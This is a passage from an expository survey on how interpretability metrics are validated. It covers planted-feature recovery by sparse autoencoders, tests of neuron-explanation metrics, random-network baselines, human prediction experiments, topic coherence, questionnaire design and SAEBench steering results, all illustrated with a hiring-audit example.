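Linear maps, which can only rotate or reflect the activations, gave different results. In the largest model, their accuracy rose during training roughly as the model learned the task and approached 100 percent only at the end, as one would want from a valid metric. But this doesn't settle which map to use, because networks appear to store some information non-linearly, and a linear map would miss it. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, which suggests even they had learned part of the task. Sutter and colleagues lean toward the linear account in this case but say they can't justify the preference formally.

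Testing on new material can expose a map that has learned too much. The flexible map worked on new sentences with familiar names, but its accuracy was low when the names hadn't appeared in training. An ordinary test set would not have revealed this problem. An auditor who reads that a network "implements" an algorithm with 100 percent accuracy should therefore ask how flexible the map was, how accurate it was on an untrained copy of the network, and what was new in the test data.

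Mechanistic Validity recommends publishing two baselines with every such score, one from random directions and one from the untrained network. In its hypothetical example, a trained network's accuracy of 0.48 looks comparable to published results. Random directions reach 0.38 and the untrained network 0.33, so the trained network beats them by 0.10 and 0.15.

### Recovering planted features

Comparisons with random networks can show that a score is too easy to get, but not whether an SAE found the right features, because nobody knows the true features of a real language model. Korznikov and colleagues therefore also generated artificial activations whose true features were known. They made 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and produced each data point by adding up about 20 of them in varying strengths. They then trained four SAE designs on this data, giving each the correct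 number of features and the correct average number of active features.

| SAE design | Features recovered when all were equally common | Features recovered when frequencies varied |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

When all features were equally common, the three weaker designs still explained about 67 percent of the variance, which many researchers would consider fairly good. Yet BatchTopK came close to only three of the 3,200 planted directions. TopK's near-perfect result shows that the data contained enough information to find the directions. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on how many features can be active for each data point, which leaves fewer other ways to reconstruct the data.

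The condition in which feature frequencies vary is more realistic, because they vary widely in real text. In that condition, all four designs explained about 71 percent of the variance but recovered mainly the most common features. The rarest feature might appear only once in about 300,000 data points, so ignoring it barely increases reconstruction error. But an auditor may care most about a rare feature, such as one that responds to the name of a small ethnic association on a résumé.

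Because the artificial features were independent of each other, unlike concepts in language, Korznikov and colleagues repeated the test on SynthSAEBench, an artificial benchmark with correlated features. With 20 active features, TopK's directions had an average similarity of 0.64 to the nearest planted ones, compared with 0.31 to 0.44 for the other designs. Explained variance was again misleadingly high, at 0.77 or more for every design, but it ranked the four designs in the same order as recovery did. A developer could have used explained variance to choose the best of these SAEs, but not to claim that it had found the features.

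A method that recovers planted features in artificial data may still fail on real data. On Gemma's real activations, partly frozen versions of TopK performed nearly as well as the fully trained version, as was also true of the other designs. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that TopK's advantage came from the simplified setting. Failure to recover planted features in easy conditions is therefore stronger evidence against a method than success is for it.

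### Spoiling a correct explanation

A researcher can also start from a correct explanation and deliberately make it worse. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, illustrate this with a unit that fires on pets. They imagine six pictures, showing two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Recall is the share of the unit's activating pictures that show the named concept. Precision is the share of pictures showing the concept that activate the unit. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of pictures that both activate the unit and show the concept, divided by the number that do at least one.

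| Explanation | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Pet (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Animal | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

"Pet" gets the same recall as "animal" and the same precision as "dog", so only IoU scores the correct explanation, "pet", above both alternatives. Many researchers show raters only the inputs that activate a unit most and ask whether the explanation fits them. This amounts to measuring recall, so it tends to reward labels that are too broad.

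Oikarinen and colleagues turned the example into two general tests. One randomly deletes half of the correct concept's labels, which makes the explanation too narrow, and the other adds wrong labels, which makes it too broad. A reliable metric's score should fall in both cases. Five of 18 metrics passed both tests: Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) and the area under the precision-recall curve. AUROC failed, and so did correlation when the researchers calculated it as OpenAI had, from a mixture of top-activating and random inputs.

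Rare concepts often cause trouble. Suppose a unit fires on 10 of 10,000 pictures and its explanation fits exactly those ten. Deleting half of the labels makes the explanation wrong about five pictures, which lowers its accuracy only from 1 to 0.9995 but its IoU from 1 to 0.5. Detection tests reduce this problem by using similar numbers of active and inactive passages.

These tests are harder to pass than Chen's shuffling test, which replaces each explanation with an unrelated one. A metric can easily score "pet" above "interest rates" and still not score it above "animal". Oikarinen and colleagues consider passing both tests necessary but not sufficient for a metric to be reliable.

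Researchers can apply the same idea to circuits by writing an algorithm and building a network that runs it. In the invented XOR network, a search method that returns only units 1 and 2 gets a perfect accuracy score but finds only half of the planted circuit. Researchers can detect the omission only by comparing the result with the network's design.

A benchmark with a known circuit should also count false alarms. Mechanistic Validity considers a network with 144 attention heads, a type of component, of which 12 belong to the circuit. If a method selects 24 heads, including all 12 correct ones, it has missed nothing and wrongly selected only 9 percent of the other heads, but half of its selections are wrong. The site also warns against using a circuit that researchers discovered with similar tools as the answer key, since some agreement would then be automatic. A planted circuit avoids this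 problem, although networks that people design may be tidier inside than networks that learn from data. (Audit experiments plant flaws in a model's behavior instead, which tests the auditor along with the tools.)

### Which claims a random network can refute

Heap and colleagues raise an objection to their own result. A random network still computes something, even if it only preserves the structure of its input, and an SAE may describe that computation correctly. The label for the "papers" feature, for example, is true. If auto-interpretability scores measure only how well a short description predicts when a feature fires, they should be high for a random network whose features are easy to describe, and failing to distinguish that network from a trained one doesn't make them inaccurate.

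The objection is valid, but it narrows what the score means. Adebayo and colleagues had likewise conceded that a saliency map that ignores a network's weights may still reveal something about its architecture, but they said people should use such a map only for tasks where knowing the architecture is enough. Whether a comparison counts as a null model therefore depends on the claim being tested.

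| Claim | Comparison that should score low | If it scores high |
|---|---|---|
| The label says when this feature fires | The label of another feature | The scorer doesn't depend on the label |
| The feature reflects something the network learned | Features from the same network with random weights | The pattern may come from the text or the architecture |
| Training the SAE found the feature | An SAE with a random encoder | Chance patterns in a large set of features may be enough |
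| The network carries out this algorithm | The same kind of map, trained on an untrained network | The map may be carrying out the algorithm |

Subtracting a random network's score from a trained network's doesn't measure how much the trained network learned. If the trained network scores 0.90 and the random one 0.87, all the trained network's features could still be products of learning. Their labels could score only slightly higher because abstract concepts are harder to describe than single words. Researchers need a different measure, on which learned features should differ from a random network's, as Heap and colleagues tried to provide with entropy.

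The developer in the hiring audit could randomize the weights of a copy of the screening model, train a second SAE on it, and score the labels the same way. Suppose the copy's labels predict when its features fire with an accuracy of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the real model. The copy has learned nothing about applicants, but an auditor reading its labels would probably still find features for surnames and street names, because those words appear in the applications. Finding a "surnames" feature in the real model is therefore weak evidence that the model uses surnames to make decisions. The developer can still claim that the real model's labels predict when features fire with that accuracy. To claim that the model uses a concept, the developer has to suppress the concept's feature, measure how the hiring decisions change, and show that suppressing a random direction of the same strength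 changes them less.

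## Evidence from people: experiments and questionnaires on understanding

If suppressing the "home address" feature changes the screening model's decisions, the developer has good evidence that the model uses addresses, but not that reading the label helps an auditor understand the model. Anyone who claims that a metric measures understandability needs results from people. In the hiring audit, such results would test the extrapolation from the scoring model to a human auditor.

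Researchers collect evidence from people through experiments, which test what people can do after seeing an explanation, and questionnaires, which record what people think of it.

### A forward simulation experiment, step by step

In a poorly designed forward simulation experiment, participants can predict a model's output without understanding the model. The explanation may reveal the answer. For example, LIME, a popular method that imitates a model near one input with a short weighted formula, displays the model's predicted probability. Participants can also solve the task themselves instead of thinking about the model, as language models did when they replaced human participants. If participants may skip cases, a method that explains only a few easy ones will look better than it is.

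Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed a test that closes these loopholes. It has four phases:

1. Participants study 16 examples with the correct answer and the model's prediction for each, but no explanations.
2. They predict the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs, without looking back at the examples.
3. They return to the same 16 examples, which now come with explanations.
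4. They predict the model's output for the same new inputs again, and the researchers compare the two rounds.

Participants have to answer every time. The model is wrong on half of the inputs, so knowing the correct answers doesn't help them predict its output. In a counterfactual version of the test, participants see an input and the model's prediction, then say what the model would predict if a few words or values changed.

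Hase and Bansal tested five explanation methods with 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One model judged whether movie reviews were positive, and another judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They found two clear improvements. LIME raised participants' accuracy by about 11 percentage points on the income data, and a method that shows a similar known case raised it by about 10 points on the counterfactual test. They made 20 such comparisons, so they could expect about one significant result by chance. The margins of error were wide, between 8 and 13 points either way, so other methods may have helped by amounts the experiment could not detect.

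One failure shows why a true explanation may not help. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. A method called Anchor, which looks for a condition that is enough to produce the prediction, returned only the word "bittersweet". Participants then had to predict the model's output for a version of the review with "teary" in place of "bittersweet" and two other words changed. Anchor's rule covers only reviews that contain "bittersweet", so it didn't apply to the altered review. Across all methods, only 7 of 13 responses to this item were right.

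Hase and Bansal attributed any gain between the two rounds to the explanations. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, objected that practice could have produced some of the gain, because participants always saw the same inputs first without explanations and then with them. In their own experiments, they gave explanations to only some participants.

### What correct predictions leave open

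A participant can predict a model's outputs well without knowing how the model works. *ALMANACS* (2023), a benchmark for explanations of language models, notes that when new cases resemble the old ones, filling in the gaps between known answers may be enough to predict the new ones. A loan officer who has seen 50 of a model's decisions could predict the next one by recalling the most similar applicant. The benchmark therefore tests predictions on inputs that differ systematically from the examples.

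Two rules can also give nearly the same predictions. Suppose a model penalizes young applicants, but a loan officer thinks it penalizes short work histories. Since most young applicants have short work histories, the officer's predictions will usually be right. But the officer won't notice that the model discriminates by age, and will tell a rejected 24-year-old to stay in the same job longer, which won't help.

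People may predict a model's decisions correctly without knowing its rule, so researchers can also ask about the rule directly. In *Alterfactual Explanations* (2022), participants first predicted an AI's decisions and then rated how relevant three inputs (parchment color, word count and year of creation) had been to those decisions. Someone may also know that a model adds up 30 weighted inputs but be unable to do the sum, and so fail to predict its output. Successful prediction is therefore some evidence of understanding, and it is stronger evidence when the test cases are unfamiliar and participants can also name the rule.

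### A coherence score that replaced human judges

Topic-model researchers had to validate a metric against people years before anyone scored SAE features. A topic model sorts a collection of documents into themes without human guidance and represents each theme as a list of probable words. Researchers used to judge these models by how well they predicted the words in unseen documents. *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) tested whether models that predicted well also produced themes that made sense to people.

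Chang and colleagues showed people the five most probable words of a topic mixed with one intruder from another topic. Most people quickly spot "apple" among "dog, cat, horse, pig, cow", but they can only guess when the topic's words are unrelated. The score was the share of people who found the intruder. The study tested three kinds of topic model on articles from the *New York Times* and Wikipedia, with eight people per task. The correlated topic model generally made the best statistical predictions but did worst on the intruder test. The test may have been somewhat unfair to this model, because it finds topics that are related to each other, and an intruder from a related topic is harder to spot.

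Testing every model on people is slow, so researchers looked for a formula that agreed with human judgments. They settled on normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which measures how often two words occur near each other compared with chance:

$$\mathrm{NPMI}(w_i,w_j)=\frac{\log\dfrac{P(w_i,w_j)}{P(w_i)\,P(w_j)}}{-\log P(w_i,w_j)}$$

Here $P(w_i)$ is the share of short stretches of text that contain word $w_i$, and $P(w_i,w_j)$ is the share that contain both words. If each word appears in 1 percent of stretches and they appear together in 0.5 percent, NPMI is 0.74. NPMI is 0 for words that occur together only as often as they would by chance and 1 for words that always occur together. A topic's coherence score combines the values for all pairs of its leading words. In 2014, Lau and colleagues found that these scores correlated with human judgments, so the metric had better support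 than most interpretability metrics have today.

Researchers then stopped using human evaluations. Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, examined 40 papers on neural topic models. All 40 claimed more coherent topics than earlier models, and none included a systematic human evaluation. The evidence for the metric, NPMI, came from an older kind of model, so Hoyle and colleagues compared one older model with two neural ones, using at least 15 people per topic. D-VAE, one of the neural models, had clearly the highest NPMI score. People were better at finding intruders in D-VAE's topics but rated the older model's topics higher.

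NPMI had a positive but modest correlation with human scores on individual topics, between 0.27 and 0.48 for the main versions of the metric. To test how this affected comparisons between models, Hoyle and colleagues repeatedly drew two random sets of 50 topics and treated them as the output of two models. Depending on the version, between 31 and 48 percent of the significant differences in NPMI had no matching difference in the human scores.

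The following topics are among those on which NPMI and people disagreed most.

| First words of the topic | NPMI | Average rating (1 to 3) | People who found the intruder |
|---|---|---|---|
| inc, 6mo, earns, otc, rev | 0.56 | 1.60 | 77% |
| bedroom, room, bath, taxes, year | 0.30 | 2.00 | 23% |
| medicaid, medicare, hospitals, welfare, uninsured | 0.13 | 2.80 | 96% |
| city, mayor, state, new_york, new_york_city | 0.09 | 2.53 | 100% |

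The topic in the first row consists of abbreviations from financial reports, which often occur together but mean little to most readers. Such specialized topics tended to get higher NPMI scores. Participants said they knew most of the words about 70 percent of the time for D-VAE and more than 90 percent of the time for the other two models. The topic in the second row comes from real estate listings. It makes sense to someone who knows the newspaper, so the low human score may be due more to the choice of participants than to the quality of the topic.

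The evidence for a metric can therefore stop applying when the models change, even if the metric's formula stays the same. If a researcher shows that detection scores predict human understanding for one SAE design, they would have to check again for a very different design, especially one with more specialized features.

### Do better-scoring heatmaps help people more?

Most metrics for saliency maps never had evidence like that of Lau and colleagues. Colin and colleagues tested whether the deletion metric, which belongs to the same family as AOPC, predicts how useful a map is. They recruited 1,150 people online for three tasks, each with a different image classifier. One classifier told huskies from wolves partly by the background. Another distinguished leaves from two plant families, which most people can't do. The third often confused kit foxes with red foxes.

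Participants studied five images with the classifier's answers, predicted its answers for seven new images, and repeated this twice with fresh images. Some also saw saliency maps, but only while studying, so they could not read an answer off a map during the test. A control group saw maps that did not depend on the classifier, in case having any map made people pay more attention. The table gives the usefulness of each kind of map, summarized over the three rounds. Usefulness is the accuracy of participants who saw that kind of map divided by the accuracy of those who saw no maps.

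| Map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient-times-input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control map that ignores the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Participants shown GradCAM maps were 78 percent accurate on huskies and wolves in the first round, compared with 56 percent without maps. No map helped with foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that a map shows which part of an image the classifier used, but not which features it detected there. Highlighting the ears is enough if the two animals' ears are obviously different, but these two foxes look much alike.

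Faithfulness, as measured by the deletion metric, didn't explain these results. On the two tasks where maps helped, the least useful methods were among the most faithful. This is good evidence against assuming that a more faithful map is more useful. It is only weak evidence that faithfulness makes maps less useful, because with six methods per task, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.81 in magnitude to be statistically significant.

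In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) showed 320 lay participants photographs, each with a classifier's label and confidence score, and asked whether the label was right. Some participants also saw a heatmap, and others saw the three most similar training images with the same label. On a mix of ordinary and deliberately altered photographs, participants were right 72.4 percent of the time with only the confidence score, 72.6 percent with GradCAM heatmaps and 76.1 percent with similar images. On photographs of dog breeds, neither heatmaps nor similar images improved average accuracy, and some kinds of explanation lowered it.

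Nguyen and colleagues then compared participants' accuracy with three common metrics that check whether a heatmap overlaps with a box that people drew around the object. The correlations ranged from −0.12 to 0.22. They may be low because participants can often recognize an animal without any map, and because the comparison covered only photographs that the classifier had labeled correctly. There were also only about two judgments for each combination of photograph and map, so the accuracy for a single photograph was very unreliable, which limits how strongly it could correlate with any metric. The metrics don't measure faithfulness either, since a faithful map for a classifier that uses the background should highlight the background, and would therefore score poorly.

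### Setting the correctness of explanations by design

Comparing existing methods also makes it hard to tell why one helps people more than another, even with more participants. GradCAM produces smooth blobs, while gradient maps are fine speckles. If people do better with GradCAM, the reason could be the faithfulness of its maps, their simplicity or their appearance. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* by making explanations that differed only in how correct they were.

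Participants saw curves of 200 points that combined random ups and downs with a planted feature 30 points long, a peak in class A and a valley in class B. The random part had peaks and valleys of similar size, so participants could not find the planted feature by eye. A heatmap over the curve showed which region the "AI" had used. In the fully correct condition, the heatmap was centered on the planted feature. In the other conditions, the researchers slid it sideways until only 85, 70 or 55 percent of the highlighted region covered the feature. All heatmaps had the same kind of noise and smoothing, so they looked alike.

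The researchers simulated the AI by defining its answer as the class of the planted feature, so they knew the correct explanation exactly. Even a fully correct heatmap showed only where to look, so participants had to work out that a peak there meant class A and a valley meant class B.

The 200 participants had at least a bachelor's degree and lived in Britain or the United States. Baer and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to one level of correctness. Participants predicted the AI's answer for 20 training curves, seeing the true answer after each, and then for 20 test curves without feedback. Afterward they described the rule in their own words. Random guessing would give 50 percent accuracy.

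| Correctness of the heatmaps | Participants | Average test accuracy | Standard deviation | Participants who described the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 23.7 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17.9 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 13.1 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 12.5 | 2 |

Less correct explanations clearly reduced people's accuracy. Compared with 100 percent correctness, accuracy was 14.6 points lower at 70 percent and 16.5 points lower at 55 percent. At 85 percent it was 6.6 points lower, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether improving an explanation from 85 to 100 percent correctness would help people a lot or not at all.

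Participants' accuracy did not drop significantly further when the correctness of the explanations fell from 70 to 55 percent. Baer and colleagues had decided in advance to treat a difference as unimportant if they could rule out a loss of 10 points, or two more errors in 20 trials, and here they could. But participants in the 70 percent group were already only 4.4 points above guessing, so a 10-point drop would have put them below chance. They interpret the overall pattern as a threshold, somewhere between 70 and 100 percent correctness, below which explanations stop working. A steady decline that levels off at chance would fit the results about as well, because the losses from 100 to 85 percent and from 85 to 70 percent were similar in size.

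The participants were also split in a way the averages don't show. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 got at least 80 percent of the 20 test curves right, while many of the others stayed near 50 percent. When the heatmaps were 70 or 55 percent correct, nobody scored above 75 percent. Less correct explanations mainly reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI. When asked for the rule, 23 people across all groups described only the heatmap, not the curve, so some may never have understood how to read the explanation.

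Many of those who predicted well could not state the rule. Of the 23 best performers with fully correct heatmaps, 12 described it correctly, nine described a different rule and two reported no pattern. Luck can't explain their scores, since someone who guesses has only about a 0.6 percent chance of getting 16 or more curves right. The 11 who didn't describe the rule correctly may have learned to associate certain shapes with certain answers, or they may have known the rule but been unable to put it into words. A few descriptions may also be in the wrong category, since two people coded them independently and agreed on 86.5 percent. Other participants described the rule correctly but predicted less well. When the heatmaps were 85 percent correct, nine of the 17 who described the right rule got fewer than 16 curves right.

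Baer and colleagues assigned people to groups at random and changed only the heatmap's position, so they can attribute the differences in accuracy to correctness. Comparisons of existing methods can't support that conclusion. Because the curves were abstract, participants also couldn't rely on what they knew about dogs or birds.

This control makes the task very different from normal use. A real model may rely on hundreds of inputs at once, and a real explanation can be wrong in more ways than pointing slightly to one side. Correctness here means overlap with a known region, so a value of 85 percent doesn't correspond to any particular AOPC or circuit faithfulness score. Every group saw heatmaps, so the experiment can't show whether poor heatmaps were merely useless or drew attention away from the right place.

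### How researchers build a questionnaire

Adding a few questions to the end of a study takes less preparation than running an experiment of this kind. In psychology, a set of questions that together produce a score is called a scale. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) presents the most relevant example, the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, which measures how far users feel that they understand an AI system. Participants rate their agreement with statements such as "This explanation of how the [software, algorithm, tool] works has sufficient detail."

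Hoffman and colleagues listed qualities from earlier research, such as completeness and usefulness, and wrote nine statements about them. They then asked 35 people at a meeting of researchers on explainable AI whether each statement was essential, useful or unnecessary for measuring satisfaction. They dropped one statement, about irrelevant details, because many people found it confusing. Agreement among the judges was moderate; group averages ranged from 0.43 to 0.60 on an index where 0 means that half the judges consider a statement essential or useful and 1 means that all do. Hoffman and colleagues accepted the scale even though some of these averages fell below 0.50, the minimum they cite.

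Hoffman and colleagues also tested whether the scale could tell good explanations from bad ones. Eight volunteers rated explanations of things like cruise control, some written by experts and others that the researchers had deliberately made sparse and partly wrong. The good ones averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30.00, but with so few raters the difference was not statistically significant at the usual level. They call this discriminant validity, but Campbell and Fiske's sense of the term requires showing that satisfaction differs from other constructs, such as liking the software or finding the text easy to read, which this test did not do.

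Researchers commonly check a scale's internal consistency with Cronbach's alpha, which rises when people who agree with one statement also tend to agree with the others. For this scale it was 0.86. But a high alpha doesn't prove that the statements measure the same thing. Suppose a scale has three statements about understanding and three about enjoyment, and that statements on the same subject correlate 0.70 with each other while statements on different subjects correlate 0.20. Alpha is then 0.80, which most researchers would consider good, even though the total score mixes understanding with enjoyment.

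Factor analysis can detect this. It treats each answer as the result of a hidden quality, called a factor, plus an error:

$$x_i=\lambda_i F+e_i$$

Here $x_i$ is a person's answer to statement $i$, $F$ is the factor, $e_i$ is the error, and the loading $\lambda_i$ shows how strongly the answer depends on the factor. When all the variables are standardized, the correlation between two statements that share a factor should equal the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 imply a correlation of 0.72. In an exploratory analysis, researchers look for the number of factors and the loadings that best reproduce the observed correlations. In the six-statement example, they would need two factors. In a confirmatory analysis, they fix that structure and test whether it also fits new people's answers.

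Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025) went through this whole process in *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI*. Their scale measures how well people think they understand a model's input features (not SAE features), such as a credit score or the stage of a tumor. They wrote statements based on earlier research, revised them after interviews with six experts, two small focus groups and a pilot study with 89 people, and then recruited 1,440 participants, half for the exploratory analysis and half for the confirmatory one. The final version for numerical inputs has eight statements, and the one for categorical inputs has nine.

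Both versions have two factors. One covers knowing what an input is and how people measure it, with statements such as "I know what this feature measures." The other covers whether the input is a sensible basis for the prediction. On the new data, the two-factor structure for numerical inputs had a comparative fit index of 0.989, where 1 is best and at least 0.90 is usually acceptable. A single factor reached 0.865. The two-factor structure was slightly worse than the usual limit on another fit index, RMSEA, which Rossberg and colleagues attribute to the small number of statements and the form of the data.

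This is good evidence that people's answers fall into two groups, but it doesn't show that both groups concern understanding. One statement in the second factor is "I think it is fair that the feature influences the outcome." A mortgage applicant may know exactly what a postal code is and how it affects the decision, but disagree with the statement because they think using it is unfair. Their answer would lower the understandability score even though they understand the feature, which is an example of what Messick calls construct-irrelevant variance. A focus group participant had suggested asking about fairness, and the researchers had decided that fairness was unrelated to understanding.

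Researchers often use scales less carefully than the scales' makers intended. The Explanation Satisfaction Scale has eight statements in *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026), seven in *Alterfactual Explanations* and five in the study by Baer and colleagues, so readers can't compare totals across the three. Baer and colleagues at least reported each statement separately, because nobody had fully validated the scale. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) averages several survey statements, including "I enjoyed the AI agent" and one about the agent's explanations, into one score for satisfaction with the agent. The average would not show whether someone enjoyed the agent but learned little from it, or the reverse.

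### Felt and demonstrated understanding

Even a perfectly built scale would measure only what people believe about their own understanding. Hoffman and colleagues defined satisfaction as a feeling and recommended other methods for finding out what users actually know. But they also hypothesized that satisfying explanations help users develop an accurate understanding of the AI. If so, researchers could use a questionnaire as an easier substitute for an experiment.

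Participants in the study by Baer and colleagues both predicted what the AI would do and rated the explanations, which allows a direct test of whether the ratings track understanding. In the group with 55 percent correctness, average accuracy was barely above guessing, yet 37 percent agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59 percent in the fully correct group. Averaged over the four groups, the five ratings correlated between 0.65 and 0.83 with each other, but at most 0.24 with accuracy. Someone who looked only at the ratings would have found a highly consistent scale and might have concluded that it measured understanding.

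Ratings were somewhat more informative when the explanations were fully correct, with correlations between 0.28 and 0.43. In the other groups, most correlations were close to zero. This is a serious problem for an auditor, who can't know in advance whether an explanation is correct. If ratings track understanding only for correct explanations, she can't use them to detect a bad one. Within the fully correct group, ratings also seemed informative mainly among people who predicted well. That result is tentative because it comes from splitting 51 people into two small groups by the outcome itself.

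Hase and Bansal found a similar gap. Their participants rated on a seven-point scale whether each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". A rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and 5.2 percentage points for movie reviews, and between −2.6 and 5.3 for income data. Both intervals include zero, but they also include gains large enough to be useful, so the study doesn't prove that ratings are useless. A combination of four explanation methods received some of the highest ratings but did not clearly improve anyone's predictions. In Hong and Roth's experiment with GPT-4's explanations, volunteers became much more confident but only two points more accurate.

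People's ratings may depend partly on how pleasant an explanation is to read. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation* (2018) reports that Lage and colleagues found lower satisfaction with more complex explanations. A developer who chose explanations by their ratings might therefore remove a complication that users need to know about. Ratings are the right evidence for some claims, such as that loan officers will be willing to read the explanations, but they are poor evidence that the officers have understood them. An auditor who mistakenly feels they understand an explanation could stop looking too early.

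### What a metric would have to show

To claim that a metric tracks understanding, a researcher has to show that people understand more when the score is higher and everything else stays the same. The developer in the hiring audit could adapt the design of Baer and colleagues. It would take accurate labels for a group of features and make some of them too broad or too narrow, to produce three sets of labels with average detection scores of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70. All the labels should be about equally long and easy to read. The developer would then randomly assign each auditor to one set and ask them to predict which new job applications activate each feature.

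The experiment would also need a group without labels, to show whether poor labels are worse than none, and a group with labels from unrelated features, to show whether merely having labels changes how people work. Afterward, the auditors should describe what they think each feature responds to. If both their predictions and their descriptions improve with the score, the score tracks how well these auditors understand the features. To extend the claim to the screening model, the developer would have to ask the auditors to predict hiring decisions, including decisions on applications unlike those they had studied.

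An experiment should test a score difference of the same size as the one people want to interpret. Published differences between methods are often small, such as 0.90 against 0.87. Baer and colleagues planned for about 50 people per group, which they calculated would usually be enough to detect a difference of 8.6 points in accuracy. Under the same assumptions, detecting a difference of 3 points would take about 410 people per group. Until someone runs an experiment that large, researchers can reasonably claim that labels scoring 0.90 teach people more than labels scoring 0.70 if a smaller experiment shows it, but not that 0.90 is better for readers than 0.87.

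The result would apply only to people like the participants. Nguyen and colleagues repeated their experiment with 11 machine learning experts. Similar images again helped more than GradCAM maps, by 76.7 to 68.0 percent, which suggests that the ranking may hold for both experts and lay people, though the sample is very small. The real estate topic in the study by Hoyle and colleagues suggests that results can differ between groups, because readers who know the newspaper would probably have recognized what most of the paid participants missed. A developer who has tested professional auditors can claim that a score tracks understanding for them, but would have to test job applicants to make the same claim about the applicants whom the model rejects.

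## Evidence from practical tasks and audits

A fire department that ranks recruits by a fitness test can check whether the high scorers do better in rescue drills. Testers call this outcome a criterion, and a score gains support if it predicts a criterion that people care about for its own sake. In the hiring audit, the best criterion is whether auditors find a stand-in for race when the model relies on one. Such evidence bears on the decision step, the inference that auditors can rely on the labels. Because audits are expensive, researchers have more often used practical tasks that a program can grade, such as changing what a model writes.

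### Proxy scores and practical tasks

Developers of SAEs have mostly compared designs by how well an SAE rebuilds a layer's activations with a given number of active features. To calculate one common measure, loss recovered, they substitute the rebuilt activations for the real ones and check how well the language model still predicts the next token:

$$\frac{H^*-H_0}{H_{\text{orig}}-H_0}$$

Each $H$ is the model's average prediction error. $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the error with the original activations, $H^*$ with the rebuilt ones, and $H_0$ with the activations set to zero. If these errors are 2.5, 3.0 and 12.5, the score is 0.95.

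In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) tested whether success on this measure carries over to other uses. They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs and scored them on eight metrics, some of which are based on tasks like an auditor's. The bias-removal test, for example, used a classifier that had learned to guess people's professions partly from their gender. They switched off the SAE features most closely associated with gender and measured how much better the classifier then identified professions.

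The metrics often ranked the SAEs differently. The Matryoshka design, which learns broad and narrow features together, reconstructed activations slightly worse than the leading designs but did best on five of the eight metrics, including bias removal. As SAEs grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, their auto-interpretability scores generally rose, but most designs became worse at removing bias and showed more absorption, in which a narrow feature fires in place of a broader one on some inputs. A feature for words that start with S might fire on 95 percent of them and miss the rest for no obvious reason. Similarly, a feature labeled "surnames" could mislead an auditor if it misses the surnames of one ethnic group because a separate feature responds to them.

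When a score doesn't predict a criterion, the criterion may be at fault. Chanin, who had helped to build SAEBench, trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations made from 16,384 known features (*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, 2026). Chanin compared the SAEs' scores on artificial versions of three SAEBench tests with their true quality, meaning how closely their features matched the known ones. Sparse probing, which measures whether a few features are enough to identify a concept, did well. Its rank correlations with true quality were between 0.48 and 0.87 for concepts the SAEs could at least partly capture.

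An ideal SAE built from the true features scored lower on the bias-removal test than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. When the test switched off 50 or more features, better SAEs tended to score worse. A related test of whether features keep similar classes apart had no correlation with true quality at its standard setting. Chanin advises researchers to stop using both tests. These results remove part of the case for the Matryoshka design, although that design also led on sparse probing.

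Chanin couldn't check auto-interpretability scores against the known features, because artificial features have no meaning for a label to describe. On a real SAE, the average score over five runs with different random seeds was 0.839, with a standard deviation of 0.004. An SAE's average score can therefore be far more repeatable than the single-feature scores that van der Ben and colleagues studied.

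### Auto-interpretability scores and steering

*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (October 2025) is the most direct test of auto-interpretability scores against a practical criterion. That criterion is steering, which means adding a feature's direction to a model's activations while the model writes. Strengthening a "cake" feature, for example, should produce text about cake. The researchers trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity, and gave each SAE an average auto-interpretability score and an average steering score. The steering score runs from 0 to 2 and is high only if the text contains the concept, follows the user's instruction and reads fluently.

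The correlation between the two scores, measured by Kendall's tau-b, was 0.298, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.42. This means that the SAE with the higher interpretability score steered better in about 65 percent of pairs, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. The interpretability score therefore seems to provide some information about steering. The correlation was strongest, at 0.54, among the sparsest SAEs, which had about 50 active features, and was slightly negative among SAEs with 520 or more. There were only 15 SAEs at each level, however, so these values could be due to chance.

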